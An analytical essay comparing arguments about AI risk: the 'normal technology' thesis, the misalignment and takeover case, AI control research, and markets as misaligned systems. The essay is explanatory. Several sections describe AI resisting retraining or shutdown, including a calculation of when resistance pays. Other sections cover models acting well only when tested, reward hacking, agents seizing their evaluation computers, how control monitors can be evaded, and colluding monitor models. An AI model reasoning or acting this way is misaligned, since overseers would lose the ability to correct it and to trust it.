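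"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Its example is fuzzers, programs that feed software vast numbers of unusual inputs to find those that make it fail. Fuzzers have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have gained more than attackers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. In other cases the best defence lies outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but a spam filter can still catch the fraud. Someone who gets advice on a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the authorities can intervene at each of these points.

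Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect an easy transition. They think AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as the early web did when teenagers could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

The two halves are logically independent, but the first makes the second harder to defend because defences also take time to spread. A hospital needs to learn of a flaw, test the repair and install it, while an attacker needs only one hospital that hasn't done so. The defenders who had Mythos Preview found flaws faster than they could patch them. The delays that protect a hospital's clerks from sudden redundancy also leave its computers exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this danger and name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended. They propose public investment in resilience, though they describe the US government's efforts so far as underwhelming.

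Both halves of the case also share the premise, stated by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. If they are wrong, a system might be able both to overcome the obstacles to reorganisation that slow adoption and to outwit the people who monitor it.

### How the position has changed

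In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized the thesis as a causal chain. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society. People can shape the result at each step, so they can worry less about the speed of invention. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore told readers not to become more sympathetic to the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, or less sympathetic after the next breakthrough.

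In the guide they also addressed recursive self-improvement, which they had barely discussed in the essay. They thought the field was nowhere close to it. Even if it came, they argued, it would not produce superintelligence, because an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote, however, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if self-improvement arrived.

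By November 2026 the subject had moved from a footnote to the top of their research agenda. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards self-improvement, although in their first tests AI agents could not yet do open-ended research. They still hold that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. In 2025 they stressed that controlling AI required little drastic action, but they now write that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change".

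Kapoor and colleagues place STABL on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, are at the top left. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, whose main remedy is to slow the growth of capabilities. The bottom right is for people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL is at the top right, where people take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

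In medicine, determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. Others reply that AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask how to shorten them, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations or by reforming the regulators.

The chart is useful for sorting research programmes but unfair to some opponents. Alexander and his colleagues would fall at the top left, even though they discuss bottlenecks at length and give reasons for expecting AI to overcome them. They disagree with the normal-technology view about how long those bottlenecks will last.

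### Objections to the argument

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. Alexander and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it adopts a sepsis tool, but a doctor can simply open a chatbot. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

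Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that diffusion depends on how people use a tool, not just on whether they have access to it. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of this use, since even an unreliable system can catch errors. Alexander is right that AI entered medical practices without the institutions' permission. But a doctor who asks for a second opinion remains in charge of the patient, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

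Alexander's point about AI companies is more damaging. These companies face little regulation, use AI expertly and can put a new model to work at once, so the usual delays hardly apply to them. If AI matters most in AI research, slow adoption by hospitals is irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better models would still meet obstacles outside the laboratory. Alexander expects superintelligent systems to help remove those obstacles too, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Both replies depend on how much a very capable system could achieve against institutions that resist it, which examples from hospitals cannot settle.

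The two sides also disagree about whether there is a limit to how fast learning can happen. Alexander and his colleagues note that a teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, and conclude that self-driving cars took decades because today's AI learns inefficiently from data. This is a good argument about driving, where the knowledge already exists, but it is less convincing about medicine. Even a very efficient learner would have to wait for drug trials to be run, and some trials take a long time because the disease progresses slowly.

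On control, Alexander and his colleagues distinguish an ordinary hacker from a hostile intelligence agency. Good passwords and spam filters stop the hacker. An organization that fears spies also has to know whether its own staff are loyal, and they think very capable AI would pose this second kind of problem. If the systems that defend a network are misaligned, adding more of them does not help. Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that companies test as carefully as the paperclip example assumes. In July 2025 a chatbot on a major social network began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and it was soon back in service. This is a fair objection to the claim that careless systems fail early and disappear, although no lives depended on the chatbot's decisions.

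They also object to the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree widely even about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor call non-speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. In early March 2020, many people treated a Covid pandemic as unproven because it depended on assumptions, when the sensible course was to prepare. This objection largely succeeds. Research might show that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero, but until it does, the doubt is a reason to do research, not to act as if the answer were known.

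### Objections to the word "normal"

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay by the blogger oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AI will spread slowly, but denies that this makes it normal. The blogger argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and reveals little about the technology itself. Earlier technologies helped people think, whereas AI could replace their thinking. The comparison between AI and people who use AI also seems rigged, since every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person.

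The blogger cites chess as a warning about that comparison. After the computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. According to the blogger, the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor already treat chess as an exception, so the example refutes them only if many important tasks turn out to be similar. Predicting protein shapes may be one such task. Human methods had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. Biologists still decide what to do with the predictions, but they do not improve them much by hand.

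Narayanan and Kapoor say they only want people to treat AI as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies, and never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. In the guide, they admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title. This answers the charge that they misclassified AI, but it doesn't explain why the same treatment should suit a technology with such unusual properties. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI as advanced as they describe would raise the question of whether it was conscious and deserved legal rights, which electricity never did.

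Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, makes the opposite complaint in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She objects that calling AI "normal" places it in a familiar story in which technology moves inevitably towards progress and people can only adapt. She draws on the historian David Noble, who showed how military and corporate interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America. For Watters, whether schools and employers adopt AI at all is a question of power, and they can refuse.

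She concedes that her reading may be ungenerous, and it is ungenerous to the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism and insist that people choose what a technology becomes. Her complaint fits the launch of STABL better. There, Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice as obstacles to progress. They want institutions to shape AI but show less sympathy for institutions that decide against it.

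### Can the thesis still be refuted?

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological". Hardly anyone denies that there are steps between a capability and its effects, and no event could show that there are none. The thesis goes beyond this only when it includes a prediction of how long those steps will take. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted "decades", and when people asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because, they said, such scenarios make sense only within their opponents' worldview.

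Their two predictions about human ability are easier to test. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models forecast better than the median member of the public but remain about 20 per cent behind the best human forecasters. If the institute's trend line holds, the models will draw level by mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better, so refuting the prediction would take a clear and lasting lead over trained teams with software, not just parity.

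The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. In a 2025 study that the blogger cites, GPT-4 won most one-on-one debates with people when it could tailor its arguments to them. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interest, and losing a debate does a person little harm. They would not count charitable gifts either, because people often give willingly. The blogger points instead to suicides linked to chatbots. Those cases are grave, but they don't show whether a trained human manipulator would have been less effective.

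If either prediction failed, that would weaken their account of human ability but would not affect their claim that institutions set the pace. That claim is hard to refute with news from the laboratories, because Narayanan and Kapoor now expect rapid progress there. A fair test therefore has to look at what happens after a capability arrives. They proposed one in the guide, a project to detect when AI agents become able to transform a given field, and acknowledged that crossing such a threshold would put their thesis under much greater strain. They have also said that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wholly wrong than slightly wrong. If agents became able to transform law or medicine, and then took over most of the profession's work within two or three years while the old licensing and liability rules were still in force, that would show the bottlenecks were weaker than Narayanan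 and Kapoor believed.

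## The case that advanced AI is an alignment problem without precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give people time to find AI's faults and correct them. Many researchers who study alignment reply that time helps only while people can still make corrections. They fear that a very capable AI system with the wrong goals would try to stop its makers from changing it or switching it off, and might succeed. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

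1. People can build AI systems that outperform them at most cognitive work.
2. Training does not reliably give such systems the goals that their developers intend.
3. A capable system with other goals has reason to resist correction.
4. If it resists successfully, people may never regain control.
5. The usual cycle of accident, lesson and regulation may therefore fail.

In this argument, a goal is an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about in many situations, whether or not the system has feelings. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, because it finds winning moves in positions that nobody prepared it for.

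People who find every premise plausible can still reach very different estimates of the risk. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). At 50 per cent each, the result is about 6 per cent, which would still be a very large risk of a permanent loss.

### From Good to *AI 2027*

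The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the classic statement of the first premise in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he said little about how to make it docile.

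The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out two relevant arguments in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a system kind. He also argued that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals. These steps include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and gaining resources. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove a theorem can't finish the proof if somebody switches it off.

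Whether an AI system does better by resisting retraining depends on its chance of success. Suppose the system would reach its goal with probability *p* if it kept running unchanged, but only *q* if its operators retrained it. Resistance works with probability *r*, and if it fails, the operators scrap the system. The system does better by resisting when *rp* > *q*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, it should cooperate until its chance of resisting successfully passes about 22 per cent. A weak system may therefore behave well whatever its goals are, then resist once it is more likely to succeed. Bostrom called this change a treacherous turn.

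In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI focus on how AI systems are trained. Engineers run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. They don't write the system's goals, and nobody can yet read those goals off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food and had many children, yet produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They also argue that engineers will get only one real attempt, because every earlier test takes place on systems too weak to take over. The method then has to work on the first system strong enough to do so, much as a space probe has to work after launch, when nobody can reach it for repairs.

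*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, and it calls for an international ban. Its comparison of AI training with evolution is good reason to expect some gap between what developers reward and what they get. The comparison is much weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because developers, unlike evolution, can examine a system, change the training and try again. The book's near-certainty depends mainly on the claim that none of those earlier attempts will carry over to a superintelligence.

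The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, applies the premises to a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company trains AI mainly to speed up its own research, and each version helps to build the next. China steals one version, so both the company and the US government fear losing their lead. By the autumn of 2027, the newest system works faster than the human staff can follow, and its training has taught it to appear honest without making it honest. Researchers find evidence that it is working against them, and someone leaks this to the press.

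The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, the system designs a successor that is loyal to it, people hand over more and more of the economy and the armed forces to AI, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company shuts the system down and rebuilds from older models whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

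The *AI 2027* team regarded 2027 as plausible but early. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor from November 2025, three of the team gave median dates for AI that could do virtually everything people do: 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland. Each date was two to four years later than in April. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent, while his opponent in the discussion, the researcher Ege Erdil, put it at about 20 per cent.

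### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

Good's intelligence explosion and the single attempt described in Yudkowsky and Soares's book both suggest a sudden jump in AI progress. *AI 2027* forecasts continuous progress that speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, has long argued that progress will be more gradual. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made modern chatbots possible.

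In 2018 Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19 per cent annual growth, so even his "slow" case would be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

His 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes two ways of losing control without a jump. In one, AI pursues what people can measure instead of what they want. For example, systems that advise a police force might reduce reported crimes while crime itself continues. In the other, some systems gain influence because seeking it scored well in training. They behave well until a war or another shock makes many of them fail at once. By then, society depends on them too much to switch them off.

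| Premise | If progress is sudden | If progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people | It happens within months | It happens over years |
| Training gives the wrong goals | Fixes tested on weaker systems may not carry over | Developers can test fixes on each generation, but may teach systems to hide their faults |
| The system resists correction | The first serious attempt may succeed | Early attempts probably fail and give warning |
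| People can't regain control | One system, or many copies of it, seizes power | People depend on AI too heavily to turn it off |

None of the four premises requires a sudden jump in capability, but the conclusion is much stronger with one. In the calculation above, a system that resists as soon as resistance is worthwhile will fail almost four times in five. If capability grows slowly, people should see such failures before they face a system that succeeds. A system could wait for better odds, but its developer might replace it in the meantime with a successor that has different goals.

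Christiano's timetable has since become much shorter. He once introduced his subject to a workshop as "a little bit on the crazier end" (Christiano 2023, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*). In November 2026, during a series of three public lectures in Toronto, he told the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that the American president could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military.

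In Christiano's account, developers reward systems for scoring well, and some systems learn to raise the score by cheating or deceiving people. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The surest way to keep a high score is to control whatever awards it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident followed most of the path to a takeover, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

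*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the remaining steps. Agents inside an AI company gain control of it and copy themselves to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the government.

The step from an AI taking over a company to taking over the world is the least certain. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi (2026) finds the danger real but lists several ways the AI might stop short of a wider takeover. It might get its reward and lose interest in further control, it might decide that the risk was too great, or people might notice while they could still act. He also observes that, apart from the dates, Christiano could have described much the same dynamics in 2016.

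Christiano says that no model or comparable set of past events can supply a probability, and that any figure is a personal opinion. His own is close to 50 per cent if companies develop AI in the fastest and easiest way. In *Paul Christiano*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) that without a slowdown there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and that the risk of a takeover in that year was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. He changed his mind because of striking results in mathematics and new data on the pace of AI research. Estimates that change this much in two months depend heavily on how one reads the latest news, and Christiano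 himself described some of the data as low-confidence.

He also sees a reason not to wait for clearer warnings. If a company discovered that it was losing control of its systems, it would want to stop developing them. But a rival state could steal the model and carry on, so stopping might achieve little. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets.

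### Reactors and aircraft do not resist repair

In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it split and traced the fault to metal fatigue, which helped engineers design safer aircraft. The test worked because a fuselage behaves in a tank much as it does in the air. Aircraft and nuclear reactors can fail disastrously, but an advanced AI might also behave differently in testing than in use and try to get around attempts to correct it.

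Tests may be less informative for AI than for other products. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models now routinely recognised when people were testing them. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that engineers had written to cut emissions only during official tests. An AI system could learn to behave well only in tests without anyone intending it, because it was rewarded for good behaviour during them.

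Some parts of the problem do have precedents. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and companies search new laws for loopholes. Societies usually manage such opponents because people can out-think bacteria, and because even a powerful company needs workers, customers and courts. Advanced AI could remove both advantages, which no earlier technology has threatened to do. Inspectors could not out-think a system more capable than they are, and a system that could run factories and data centres without human labour would not depend on people as a company does.

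### Whether the argument treats AI as human

In 2019 the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected that people were projecting their own nature onto machines. They argued that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, but that engineers have no reason to build such drives into AI and intelligence alone doesn't create them.

Bostrom's argument withstands this objection because it doesn't assume a survival instinct. The theorem-prover resists being switched off only because that would stop it from finishing its proof. But the argument does assume that a system pursues an outcome consistently, over a long period and in unfamiliar situations. A chatbot that answers one question and stops shows little sign of doing so. The assumption becomes more plausible as companies train agents to complete long tasks in whatever way works.

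Others find hope in the comparison with humans. The computer scientist Craig Kaplan, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, debated the orthogonality thesis with the podcaster Liron Shapira in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*. They disagreed about whether intelligence makes an AI more thoughtful. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that today's systems are mostly nice. Language models may have absorbed human decency from the human writing they learn from, but later training for high scores could wear it away. Good behaviour today is some evidence about the next model, but weak evidence about systems that far outnumber and outperform people, because by Bostrom's calculation, weak systems would behave well in any case.

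### Whether control can replace alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would limit what a system can reach and monitor what it does, whatever its goals are. Researchers in a field called AI control go further and assume that the system is actively hostile. In 2023 the non-profit Redwood Research had GPT-4 write code and try to hide deliberate flaws in it. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, rated how suspicious each piece of code looked, and trusted reviewers, who could check only a limited amount, examined the most suspicious pieces. With such a method, people can get useful work from a misaligned system without first making it trustworthy.

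Control works best against repeated misbehaviour. If each act of sabotage has an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, 44 acts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one detection. But a system that makes a single, decisive attempt has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice. Control therefore has to prevent any one act from being decisive, which becomes harder as people give AI more authority.

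The monitors are another weak point. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects people will soon struggle to follow large parts of AI development and will need AI to review AI. Kaplan welcomes AI review because AI systems could check one another's work faster than people can think. His plan depends on the systems having different faults. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar data, may miss the same sabotage or cooperate in it. Control looks like a sound defence against systems near human ability, but nobody has shown that it would work against much stronger ones.

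### Warnings from inside the companies

On September 8, Coxon announced his resignation on X. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

The sceptics' charge that talk of catastrophe helps to sell AI is hard to apply to Coxon. He left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before. He is sincere, but he has not witnessed everything he fears. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. His remark about models recognising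 tests is direct evidence on an important point, while his claim about extinction is mainly evidence of what his colleagues believe. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he asks for more coordination between companies and suggests that even a temporary pause on improving models may be necessary.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude. Two days later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded that models will clearly be intelligent enough "to automate all of AI research" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). He warned that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits.

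The proof was weak support for his argument when he wrote. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, noted the next day that nobody had checked the work. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, however, reported that the proof had passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Even a correct proof would support only the premise about capability, because nobody can infer a system's goals from a proof it helped to find. Mathematics is also unusually suitable for training AI, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

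Wang also wrote, in a passage quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". These are close to the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades to overcome. Wang treats them as details but doesn't explain why they should disappear quickly.

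Wang's interests are mixed. Meta planned to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, and it gains if investors believe that superintelligence is near, but he was praising a competitor's model. In a second post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he cited Mark Zuckerberg's call for all companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI. This policy may be wise, but it would also suit a company with billions of customers that is trying to catch up in research. Wang added that other companies' leaders had already said much of this, so his post is hardly an independent observation.

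Staff testimony is also weak evidence more generally, because people who expect AI to be dangerous may be more likely to work on its safety, and a researcher who leaves in alarm attracts far more attention than an unworried one who stays. Staff members also share information and persuade one another, so ten warnings may contain little more evidence than one. Infobae repeats a similar point from the technology site Gizmodo, that some AI safety groups raise money and benefit from urgency, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation.

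The best reply is that insiders have seen things outsiders can't. Christiano complained in Toronto that companies hold the crucial information. He said that three researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic but could not publish the results. This is a good reason to investigate the warnings and a better reason to demand the data, because the public can't tell from anyone's alarm which premises the private evidence supports.

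### What the two camps agreed on

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* was hard to find. But at a workshop that July, Kapoor, Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Carlini wrote the first draft of the joint statement that appeared in Asterisk in November.

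The key term in the statement is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. Both camps agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor would take its arrival to mean that their framework had failed. They think it would have to learn from long contact with the real world, whereas *AI 2027* says it could emerge from automated research inside a company.

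Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current path, and that tests will often miss the misalignment. They want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and to build controls that work even if alignment fails. They also agree that no current AI should have independent control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. These points are a large concession by Narayanan and Kapoor's side to the premise about training. The *AI 2027* side concedes in return that control can work on weaker systems, but expects it to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

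One of their shared forecasts, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. The work on the Riemann Hypothesis came only a year after they made it. Whether that work counts against the forecast depends on how much Alpöge contributed, since he says he guided Claude through the proof.

They also agree that the most dangerous development would be rapid gains made in secret, whether or not they expect automated research to produce an explosion of capability. Such gains could be catastrophic because nobody outside the company would know there was anything to oversee. They want companies to promptly publish their models' latest capabilities, the rules they try to instil in those models, and any safety incidents.

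## The case that markets and institutions are what must be aligned

The joint statement in Asterisk concerns AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, argues that companies and markets already pursue the wrong goals, so he sees no need to choose between calling AI ordinary competition and calling it an alignment problem. People put up with competition because it usually serves them, but it can drift away from their interests much as a badly designed AI system can, which makes this a problem of alignment in the wide sense.

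### Profit and engagement as goals

Nick Bostrom imagined an AI-run factory told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over the world's resources and eventually decides that people are in the way. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly Media, 2023), O'Reilly wrote that "we have already created a race of paperclip maximizers", by which he meant corporations. He took the comparison from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross.

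The people who run corporations could restrain them. In *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*, O'Reilly grants that executives and boards try to, but says they often fail because "we have given the humans the same reward function as the machine". A reward function is the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training. If directors earn more when profits rise, they have good reason to approve whatever raises profits.

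Software can do harm even when it works properly. O'Reilly Media's *Maximizing paper clips* describes software that successfully maximises short-term returns to shareholders, whatever happens to everyone else, as more dangerous than failures such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading software sent American share prices plunging for a few minutes.

Profit is a proxy for how well a company serves people, which is harder to measure. Engagement, the time and attention that people give to a website, is another proxy. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation compares newsfeeds and search engines to a coin-sorting piggy bank, which recognises coins only by size and weight, and so fails when somebody cuts worthless discs to the right size.

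Engagement can be a poor proxy for a post's worth to its reader. Suppose a post's engagement is *e* = *v* + *c*, where *v* is its worth to the reader and *c* is its pull, such as suspense or anger, which holds attention without being useful. If all three are measured from their averages, and *v* and *c* are independent and normally distributed, then the average worth of posts with engagement *e* is *e* × *V*/(*V* + *C*), where *V* and *C* are the variances of *v* and *c*. If the variances are equal, half of a popular post's extra engagement reflects its worth, on average. If *C* is nine times *V*, only a tenth does. Publishers make this worse once they notice which posts the feed promotes, because anger is easier to produce than good advice. Meanwhile, engagement keeps rising, so managers who watch only that figure think the feed is succeeding.

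The best evidence in O'Reilly (2024), *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, comes from research on Amazon's search results. It found that customers tend to click on whatever is at the top, even when it is an advertisement. The most-clicked advertised products cost 17 per cent more on average than the best unpaid results, and ranked 33 per cent lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon replied that the research overstated limited data and that the company clearly labels advertisements. Labelling the advertisements doesn't change the main finding, that Amazon sold places its own system would have given to better products. But the finding covers only one part of the service, and customers may still gain overall from low prices and fast delivery.

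O'Reilly thinks AI companies will face the same temptation when their growth slows. He argues that most risks of a new technology are unpredictable, but anyone can see in advance where a company's business model conflicts with its users' interests. In October, in *Human-Pilled* (2026), he complained that AI companies study how to stop AI from going rogue, and their economists study job losses, but they don't study how to create new economic opportunities for people. A month later, in *What Happened to Silicon Valley?* (2026), he blamed shareholder capitalism, monopoly ambitions and hype for the industry's move from serving customers to extracting money from them. The media scholar Nick Couldry goes further in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), blaming a computational power "driven solely by profit-seeking".

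### Separating the technology from its market

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed a way to sort complaints about AI. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published on Schneier on Security, classes a model mixing up facts or falling for a stupid trick as a technological problem. It classes who pays for the electricity, and whether publishers lose income to models that use their work, as questions of incentives.

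For example, an AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could use the same software to give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors.

Some problems are hard to classify as either technological or commercial. Schneier and Sanders call models' flattery of people a technological problem, but they also say that developers choose to train models that please users. Such training treats users' approval as a proxy for usefulness, as newsfeeds do with engagement. Paul Christiano also worries about this kind of training. In this case, market incentives lead developers to train models toward the wrong goal.

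Schneier and Sanders also argue that nothing about AI itself requires companies to keep training larger models at enormous cost. They point to China's cheap open models and to Switzerland, where public institutions built the model Apertus using licensed data, publicly owned computers and hydropower. Apertus shows that a public body can build a useful model without seeking a profit, but it is weak evidence that one could lead the field, because it was well behind the best commercial models when it came out in 2025.

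Proponents of this view conclude that society should steer AI towards public benefit instead of slowing it down. That follows if the main danger comes from who owns AI and who profits from it, but not if training fails to give very capable systems the intended goals, because a publicly owned system could resist correction just as a private one could.

### Wages after 1780

When machines entered spinning and weaving, Britain faced a choice like the one in the doctor's practice. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which are adjusted for prices, rose by only 12 per cent. Workers' pay therefore fell by almost a quarter relative to what they produced. Allen called this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Many people spent their whole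 working lives in it. From 1840 to 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent, so workers recovered most of the lost ground. The size of the gap is uncertain because records of prices and pay are patchy, and the historian Gregory Clark has estimated faster wage growth in the early decades.

In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that nothing guaranteed the recovery, which they attribute to two changes. Later technologies, such as the railways, created new kinds of work as well as replacing old ones, so employers needed more people. Workers also gained power, as Parliament extended the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884 and gave trade unions a firm legal footing in 1871. On this account, industrial Britain was badly aligned with the interests of most of its people until they forced it to change.

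Allen's own explanation depends much less on politics. The new machines needed a lot of capital, which was scarce, so most of the early gains went to the people who owned it. They reinvested their profits, and once there was enough capital, wages rose along with output. The timing supports Allen on the first part of the recovery, because wages were rising well before most working men could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson better explain later gains such as sewers and public schooling, which required laws and taxes as well as higher pay.

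Both explanations depend on employers needing workers. More capital raised wages because somebody had to run the machines, and strikes were a threat because they stopped the factory.

### Gradual disempowerment

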